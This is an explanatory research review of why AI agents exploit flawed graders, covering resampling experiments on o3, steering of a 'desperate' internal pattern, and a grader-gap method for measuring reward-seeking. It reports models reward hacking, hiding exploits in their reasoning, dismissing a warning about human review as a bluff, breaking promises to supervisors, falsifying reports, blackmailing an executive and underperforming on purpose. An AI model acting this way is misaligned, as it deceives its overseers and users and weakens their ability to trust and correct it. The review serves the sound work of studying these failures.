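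### Replaying an attempt from a chosen action

Agents that exploit often do something else first, such as reading the game's code. *Resampling* tests whether that earlier action made the exploit more likely. The investigator keeps the transcript up to and including the action, lets the agent continue from there many times, and records the outcomes. They then do the same from just before the action, so that the agent is free to do something different. The effect of the action is:

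average outcome from just after the action − average outcome from just before it

Suppose the hint-hack ratio is 60% in replays that start just before an action and 30% in replays that start just after it. The action lowered the ratio by 30 points, pushing the agent towards exploits. The difference between taking the action and not taking it is larger than this, because the agent may take the action again in some of the replays that start before it. If it does so in half of them, the ratio without the action must be 90%, so the full difference is 60 points.

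Kroiz and colleagues used this method on four of o3's tic-tac-toe attempts, two that ended in exploits and two that ended with hints, making 20 replays from each point. o3 often tried to read the code of the program that chose its opponent's moves, but got only an error message because the researchers had compiled that code. In the attempts that ended in exploits, this failed try still pushed o3 towards exploiting more than any other action did. In the attempts that ended with hints, going straight to the practice game mattered most. In one of these attempts, the ratio rose from about 50% to about 80% over a few actions.

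This doesn't fit well with the idea that o3 was simply weighing its options. The error message didn't reveal a loophole or change what o3 had to give up for a hint. If anything, it should have made getting around the game's code look less likely to work.

There are at least three possible explanations:

- **o3's reasoning came first.** Just before one failed try, a summary of o3's reasoning mentioned wanting to avoid hints to maximise its score. That aim could have led to both the attempt to read the code and the later exploit.
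- **o3 lost an option.** It had planned to copy the opponent's method, and the error ruled that out. A resourceful agent might then turn to tampering.
- **One attempt to get around the game made another more likely.** A model tends to continue the pattern in its context, even when the earlier attempt failed.

Replaying whole actions can't separate these explanations, because each action includes both the reasoning and the command. With an open model, an investigator could keep the command and the error message but remove the reasoning, then see whether the effect remains.

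The result also needs repeating with more replays. With 20 replays from each point, the difference between 50% and 80% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Choosing the action with the largest effect also tends to exaggerate that effect. The researchers call their evidence moderate, mainly because all four attempts showed the same pattern.

They found no such pattern in GPT-5. In one attempt, the action with the largest effect was importing the hint program directly, which let GPT-5 get hints without paying for them. But GPT-5 never did this in 20 replays from just before that action. A large effect can therefore come from a rare choice that reveals little about what usually leads a model to exploit.

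### Why one exploit leads to another

In the ten-game Wordle runs described earlier, agents often took several games to find the file containing the answer, then almost always used it again in later games. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports 20 of these runs for each of GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never exploited in this setup.

The first exploits came late, which is evidence against a fixed habit of looking for the answer as soon as a game begins. The agents could still have a habit of looking after a loss, and some may have looked earlier without finding the file.

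A simpler explanation for the repetition, which the paper calls "addictive", is that finding the file takes effort the first time and almost none afterwards. An agent that weighs effort would therefore repeat the exploit even if using it once didn't change its inclinations. In one attempt, Gemini decrypted the answer file and then considered whether the same approach would work in the next game.

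Agents exploit less when an exploit takes more work. In another Wordle experiment, the exploit rate fell steadily as the answer file became harder to reach, from the easiest version, where the agent was told the file's location, to the hardest, where the file was encrypted and hidden among many others. Qwen and Kimi exploited every time when told the location and never otherwise. But an agent can't use a file it hasn't found, so this doesn't show that the agents decided the exploit wasn't worth the effort. A better test would tell every agent where the file is and vary the number of steps needed to open it.

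To find out why an agent repeats an exploit, the investigator can change what it remembers before the next game. The exploit rates in this example are invented:

| What the agent remembers | If training instilled the habit | If it knows where the answer is | If it copies its own past behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Where the answer file is, but no exploit | 60% | 60% | 5% |
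| An earlier exploit, using a file that no longer exists | 60% | 5% | 60% |

Erasing the agent's memory is the most important test for deciding between the two main explanations. If the exploit rate then returns to its first-game level, the repetition came from the context. If the agent still exploits in most games, it probably brought the habit from training. The published experiment kept the agents' memory throughout, so their near-certain repetition of the exploit isn't evidence of a habit from training.

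### Failure and desperation inside the model

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has looked for what connects repeated failure to exploits. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. The team then fed the stories back into the model and identified the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. Anthropic emphasises that these patterns don't show whether the model feels anything.

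The team then gave the model coding tasks that were impossible to complete properly. In one, it had to sum a list of numbers faster than any general method could. The pattern for "desperate" was weak during the first try, grew stronger after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. It subsided once the tests had passed with a solution that worked only for the kind of lists they used.

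To test whether the pattern affects behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened it while the model worked, a technique called *steering*. Strengthening "desperate" increased exploits and strengthening "calm" reduced them. Weakening "calm" increased exploits about as much as strengthening "desperate" did. Anthropic's summary gives the exploit rates only in a chart, but it reports that in a separate test, an early version of the model blackmailed an executive in 22% of attempts without steering. Steering with the same two patterns moved that rate in the same directions.

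Anthropic reported similar activity in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. When the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved, the "desperate" pattern rose through its failed attempts and fell when it settled for a trivial special case. In another task, a broken tool returned no output, and the pattern built up over 847 attempts to get around the problem. The model tried writing its output into file names and sending it through network requests, and finally drafted an apology for being unable to answer. This single case shows that extreme persistence, inventiveness and a strong "desperate" signal don't always lead to a faked result.

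Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests instead that the pattern may represent the situation of having no workable option, which people happen to describe in emotional language. The situation would then cause both the pattern and the exploit, and the pattern would fall when the model found any way forward, including an exploit. Peiris points out that strengthening "desperate" led to exploits in calm, methodical prose, and weakening "calm" led to exploits with agitated outbursts.

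The calm prose is fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's interpretation, since a cause inside the model need not appear in its writing. Steering shows that changing the pattern changes behaviour, but not what the pattern represents. Peiris proposes checking when other internal features associated with exploits become active. If they become active before the "desperate" pattern rises or at the same time, the pattern is probably a by-product.

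On both interpretations, repeated failure makes exploits more likely, as we would expect if the agent were searching for anything that works. But we can't tell from either interpretation which training is responsible. Anthropic found that the emotion patterns come from pretraining and that later training changes when they become active. A model may have learned from stories about people to associate desperation with cutting corners, before any reinforcement learning. Flawed environments could then have strengthened the association by rewarding exploits after repeated failures.

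An investigator could test this by steering checkpoints from before training, copies trained with sound graders, and copies trained with flawed ones. If steering increased exploits equally in all of them, the association would predate the training. If steering had a larger effect only in the copies trained with flawed graders, rewarded exploits would be the likely cause.

### Flawed environments can also teach an agent to weigh costs

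If an agent's choice to exploit depends on what it would give up, that is evidence against a fixed habit, but not against a general habit learned in flawed environments. Suppose a training task awards 10 points for a correct answer and offers a legitimate hint that guarantees one but deducts *p* points. The agent can also exploit the grader, which catches 40% of exploits and gives them no points. Exploiting then earns 6 points on average and taking the hint earns 10 − *p*, so exploiting earns more whenever the hint deducts more than 4 points. An agent trained on many such tasks with different deductions could learn to take the hint when the deduction is small and exploit when it is large. It would look like a careful problem-solver even though it had learned when to exploit from flawed environments.

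The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which explanations the investigator is comparing. Suppose the chance that the agent responds clearly to what it gives up by exploiting is 80% if sound environments taught it a general habit, 60% if flawed environments taught it one, and 20% if it learned only specific exploits. Observing that response would favor a general habit from sound environments over specific exploits by a likelihood ratio of 4, but over a general habit from flawed environments by only about 1.3.

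Running the hint experiment on the four copies described earlier would help more. If the copies trained with flawed graders would give up less for a hint before switching to exploits than the copies trained with sound ones, the flaws would have made the agent more willing to cheat. If all four would give up the same amount, the flaws probably hadn't changed its willingness, even if they had taught it new exploits.

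### What written reasoning leaves out

Training can make an agent's reasoning less informative about why it exploited. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* trained four models on exploitable coding tasks. Prompts that prohibited exploits delayed and reduced them, but the models still learned to exploit, and their reasoning often hid or disguised the exploits. Even when the models had no objective to conceal exploits, their reasoning could fail to reveal those in the code.

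Honest-sounding reasoning may not much influence what an agent does, either. Kroiz and colleagues replayed one GPT-5 attempt 200 times from just after it had lost the practice game, and it exploited in 43 of them. In some, GPT-5 used an exploit after describing it as ethically questionable in its summarized reasoning. Replays with such concerns had a slightly lower hint-hack ratio, meaning relatively more exploits, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

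This may be partly because a model usually worries about cheating only when it is already considering it. Among the replays where GPT-5 considered an exploit, those with ethical concerns had a slightly higher ratio, but that difference could also have been chance. All the replays started from one attempt, and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

An investigator should therefore treat a stated reason as a hypothesis to test. If an open model writes that it is exploiting because a hint is too expensive, the investigator can lower the price, remove that sentence from the transcript and let the model continue. If the model still exploits just as often, the price probably wasn't the reason.

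## Testing whether the agent follows its beliefs about the grader

Reward-seeking is a third possible reason that an agent exploits a task, besides learned exploits and general resourcefulness. A reward-seeking agent has learned to work out what its grader rewards, and it acts on those beliefs even against what users or developers want. Like general resourcefulness, reward-seeking could produce exploits in any domain. It differs from persistence because a persistent agent keeps trying to finish the task, whereas a reward-seeking agent would stop if it believed that the grader rewarded stopping.

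*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, distinguishes reward-seeking from following a narrow rule. The paper's example of a narrow rule is always marking difficult tests so that the testing software skips them. An agent can follow this rule without any concept of a grader, and would keep following it after learning that graders now penalise skipped tests. A reward-seeking agent would change its behaviour. It might also never exploit anything if it believed that its graders rewarded only honest work.

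Neither exploits nor good behaviour alone can therefore show whether an agent is reward-seeking. A reward-seeking agent and an honest one act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, an investigator has to change what the agent believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too.

### A field named "reward"

The simplest way to change an agent's beliefs is through the prompt. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the model has to give a number, and a hint in the prompt links odd numbers to a field such as "reward". The researchers counted how often checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 disobeyed the user's instruction by giving an odd number.

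The model followed the hint when the field was named "reward" and, as training went on, increasingly when it was named "score" or "grade". It didn't follow the hint when the field was named "cost" or "loss". A model that acted on any conspicuous hint would have followed it under every name, so the field's meaning seems to have mattered. The model also didn't follow the hint when the field was named "evaluation", which is harder to explain, since an evaluation isn't obviously something to minimise.

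Late in training, the model followed the hint even when the researchers wrote it in an esoteric programming language that is extremely hard to read, which the model decoded by reasoning alone. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated emphatically that the developers didn't want this. When the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning, the model sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff.

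But a model may treat such a strange prompt as a puzzle and try to guess the answer its author wanted. Højmark and colleagues had this problem with prompts in which the grader and another party preferred opposite styles of code. In one case, GPT-5.5 raised the possibility that the grader's preference was a trap. Without a prefix that encouraged models to think about hidden tests, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over users by 40 percentage points and over OpenAI's leadership by 19. With the prefix, it favoured users over the grader by 5 points and OpenAI's leadership over the grader by 9.

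### Training two copies on opposite documents

Højmark and colleagues therefore put the information into the model's training instead of its prompt. They call the method *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*. It works as follows:

1. The researchers choose two mutually exclusive ways of writing code, such as building a list in a single expression (a "comprehension") or one item at a time (a "loop"). Neither is more correct.
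2. They choose another authority to set against the grader. It can be the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.
3. A language model writes about 4,600 documents on each authority's preference, in the form of news articles, memos, papers and so on. The documents describe what the authority wants, but never show an AI acting on it, because the model might simply imitate that.
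4. The researchers train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the other authority prefers loops. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
5. Both copies do the same coding tasks, with prompts that don't mention these preferences, and the researchers count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The documents include the other authority because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an EU law that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model given only the grader's preference might infer that users share it. If the documents give users the opposite preference, the model has to favour one or the other.

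In a summary of the work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the measure like this:

grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader prefers it and the other authority doesn't − rate of the feature when the preferences are swapped

Here are some examples with invented rates:

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops | Grader gap |
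|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Leans towards users | 40% | 70% | −30 points |
| Likes comprehensions and ignores both | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Subtracting removes the effect of the model's ordinary coding preferences, as the last row shows. But a model that the grader and users influenced strongly and equally would also have a gap of zero. The gap measures how much more the grader influences the model than the other authority does, so it can grow because the grader gains influence or because the other authority loses it.

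The researchers mostly report gaps in log-odds, since a rate that is already near 0% or 100% can't move much further. The 30-point gap in the example is about 1.25 in log-odds.

### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused stage of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three pairs of coding styles and every pairing of the four authorities, then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

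Averaged over these sets, the grader's advantage over users, leadership and EU law grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. This suggests that the grader gained influence. If users had lost influence over o3, for example, the gap between users and EU law should have shrunk, but it probably grew slightly.

The trend was clear on short Python problems and a task about keeping promises, but mixed on a set of ethical dilemmas and a set of standard programming exercises that the model solved as an agent. On the ethical dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users more likely fell than rose.

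The statistics also leave out some of the uncertainty. Averaged over all 14 sets, the estimated probability that the grader's advantage had grown was 1.000 for every authority it was compared with. This estimate accounts for chance in the sampled answers but not for differences between training runs, and each rate comes from one trained copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates fell within 4 points of each other, which is reassuring, although any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents. The four checkpoints also come from a single run of reinforcement learning, so another run could show a different trend.

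A more serious worry is that later checkpoints recalled the documents more often. Every checkpoint could almost always name the grader's preference when asked directly. But on the ten sets of tasks built around alignment dilemmas, the share of the longest reasoning traces that mentioned any taught preference rose from about 1% to 11%. The average gap still grew when the researchers counted only attempts that recalled the preferences correctly, though this left very few attempts from the earliest checkpoint, at most 1.1% on each of those ten sets and none on several.

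Greater recall may not be a confounder at all. The models' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences, but almost never those of users or leadership, or the requirements of EU law. Thinking of the grader whenever it writes code is part of what we mean by a model being reward-seeking. But the models may instead think of the grader because better programmers think harder about the requirements for code, and a code grader seems more relevant to these than a company's executives do. The researchers suggest testing a conflict between the grader's preferences and Python's official style guide, which is at least as relevant, but they had not yet run this test.

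The prompt-based version of the experiment didn't show the same trend. When the user's message contained the preferences, the grader's advantage over users rose from 56 to 69 points between the early and late checkpoints, but its advantage over leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the preferences were in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Højmark and colleagues conclude that prompts can be used to detect reward-seeking, but not to rank checkpoints by how strongly they seek reward.

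They reached this conclusion partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase, which is a poor reason to prefer one method over another. Their better reasons are that the late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps in the prompt-based test, and that it reasoned more about being tested. Because the two methods disagree, it is still important to check the document method on models whose inclinations are already known.

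### Breaking a promise

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the agent needs a file-editing tool that requires administrator rights. To get those rights, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking the promise.

Documents taught one copy of each checkpoint that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

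| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is difficult to explain by persistence alone. Both copies faced an equally hard task and had the same shortcut available. If the late checkpoint had learned only to finish tasks by any means, or to use a fixed exploit, it should have broken the promise about as often whatever its grader wanted. In the condition where it broke the promise only 9% of the time, it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task completed.

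The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents. So the documents about a grader that rewards completion didn't make the checkpoint less honest, perhaps because it already assumed that graders reward completion. The large change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty.

The documents described situations much like the test, in which a constraint blocks a task and the agent can either covertly violate the constraint or admit failure. This similarity made it easy for the model to apply what it had learned. However, the result also held in a second task, where the agent faces penalties unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

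### Checking the method on known models

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps correctly showed which authority each version favoured. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

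The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked less well than the other two kinds. The version trained to please users had moved towards users on all four sets, compared with the original. Even so, a small gap in the grader's favour doesn't prove that a model is mainly a reward-seeker. A change in the gap after training is more reliable evidence than its absolute size.

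The more relevant check used two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where they learned to exploit by editing the test files. These are the average gaps between the grader and the other authorities, for comprehensions on short Python problems:

| Model | Before training on exploits | After training on exploits |
|---|---|---|
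| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, and choosing between a comprehension and a loop has nothing to do with editing tests. A narrow habit of editing tests therefore seems unlikely to have raised the gap by 53 points. The gap rose much less for Kimi, which matches Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less.

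Yudelson and Ivanov, by contrast, saw no general drive to seek reward in their versions of the same two base models, which rarely looked for the maze task's reward function. The two findings may be compatible. The grader gap measures what a model does with a preference it already knows, and a model could follow a known preference without trying to discover unknown ones.

A side result shows how hard it can be to tell a habit from a motive. When Højmark and colleagues asked the exploit-trained gpt-oss-120b what some authority preferred, 23 of 96 replies contained no usable answer. Typically, the model had tried to look the answer up, for example in a code repository that didn't exist. The researchers describe this as hunting for information about the grader, but the model could just as well have been following a habit of searching a repository at the start of every task.

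### Reasoning about oversight without many exploits

The o3 results are also relevant to whether flawed environments are necessary. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya published a study of *metagaming* on OpenAI's alignment blog. They use the term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's story. The study covers the same stretch of o3's training. In one example, the model was supposed to answer questions without using code, and it reasoned about whether anyone could see that it had used some.

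Metagaming became more common during this training in tests of both alignment and capabilities. A narrower kind, in which the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests, though the training had included no alignment environments. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since in the task about falsifying a report, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed roughly the same length. The model also searched more often for the grader it assumed was there.

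A model can metagame without seeking reward, since it may think about its overseers and then ignore them. In one task, the model could lie to a safety review board about its survey answers. It reasoned more and more about oversight and reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended about where it began. The grader gap is more useful here because it measures what the model does.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that they observed very little successful specification gaming in any training environment over this period. If so, the grader gained influence over o3 while exploits rarely earned rewards. This is some evidence that reward-seeking doesn't depend on frequent rewards for exploits, but it is far from conclusive. Some exploits may have escaped notice, and the experiment with the replaceable grader function showed that even a very rare exploit can start the learning.

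Environments can also encourage an agent to think about its grader without rewarding any exploit. Some problems in SWE-bench Verified have hidden tests for features that the description leaves out. An agent that builds those features has written legitimate code, but it earns the reward by guessing what the tests check. Training on many such tasks could teach reward-seeking, even though the tasks are sound under a definition that only rules out exploits.

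*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical model in which reward-seeking can emerge without any special flaw. The model divides attempts into those that reason about reward and those that rely on a *local skill*, one that works in a particular environment. Both kinds improve with practice, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more common. Learning in one environment also partly carries over to others.

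Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts in each environment and reasons about the grader in 1% of them. Each local skill then gets 990 attempts of practice. If reasoning about the grader carries over completely between environments and local skills don't carry over at all, reasoning about the grader gets 1,000 attempts of practice across 100 environments and 10,000 across 1,000. Although it starts out rare, it eventually gets far more practice than any single local skill.

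The post's simulations favour reward-seeking more as the variety of environments increases. They assume that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. Nobody had tested these assumptions on real training runs when the post appeared, and the post describes some of the model's simplifications as unrealistic. One commenter noted that arithmetic also generalises well without being reward-seeking. An agent could respond to variety by learning honest general skills instead, which the model doesn't represent separately.

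### What each explanation predicts for the grader gap

Measuring the grader gap in copies of one model trained with sound and flawed graders would help to separate the explanations. The gaps in this table are invented, and each column describes a pure case:

| Copy of the model | Learned specific exploits | Learned persistence and inventiveness | Learned reward-seeking from rewarded exploits | Learned reward-seeking from being graded at all |
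|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Trained with sound graders | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points | 40 points |
| Trained with flawed graders | 5 points | 5 points | 40 points | 40 points |

Neither persistence nor a few fixed tricks would give an agent a reason to change its quotation marks to suit a grader. A large gap is therefore evidence that the agent learned something else, although it may have learned tricks and persistence as well. A small gap is less informative, because the agent might have a general habit of looking for loopholes without considering the grader's preferences, or it might not have recalled the documents.

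The published results can't distinguish the last two columns. The gap rose when Redwood's models learned exploits in flawed environments, but Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models, not with copies trained on the same tasks with sound graders. The gap also rose across the o3 checkpoints during real training, but the researchers didn't vary the environments.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the paper, suggests that the gap rises most when a model notices that it is earning rewards for something its developers didn't intend. If this is right, developers could measure the gap at many checkpoints and look for flawed environments wherever it jumps. They could also test whether inoculation prompts, which present exploits as acceptable, slow the increase. The post predicts that these prompts would slow the increase but not stop it.

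The same post warns that training on documents can have side effects. The researchers tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that it would lose abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark. Instead, the model sometimes concluded that it had already lost them, and did badly on purpose because it thought it wasn't clever enough to do well. The documents may also undo some of a model's safety training, in which case the copies would misrepresent the original. Recall was also weaker on long or difficult tasks, where agents tended to concentrate on the work and where exploits matter most.

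The method also doesn't show why a model wants to please its grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first motive more likely in current models. It proposes testing for the second by changing what a model believes about the grader's power over its future, instead of what it believes the grader likes.

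The most useful extension for studying specification gaming would be to change the model's beliefs about exploits. One copy of an agent would be trained on documents saying that graders reward any solution that passes the tests while users want honest work, and another on documents saying the reverse. Both would then attempt hard tasks that allow types of exploits absent from their training. If the agent exploited 40% of the tasks under the first belief and 5% under the second, its beliefs about the grader would be causing most of its exploits. If it exploited about 40% under both and could recall the documents when asked, reward-seeking would be a poor explanation for the exploits, even if the agent had a large grader gap on coding style.
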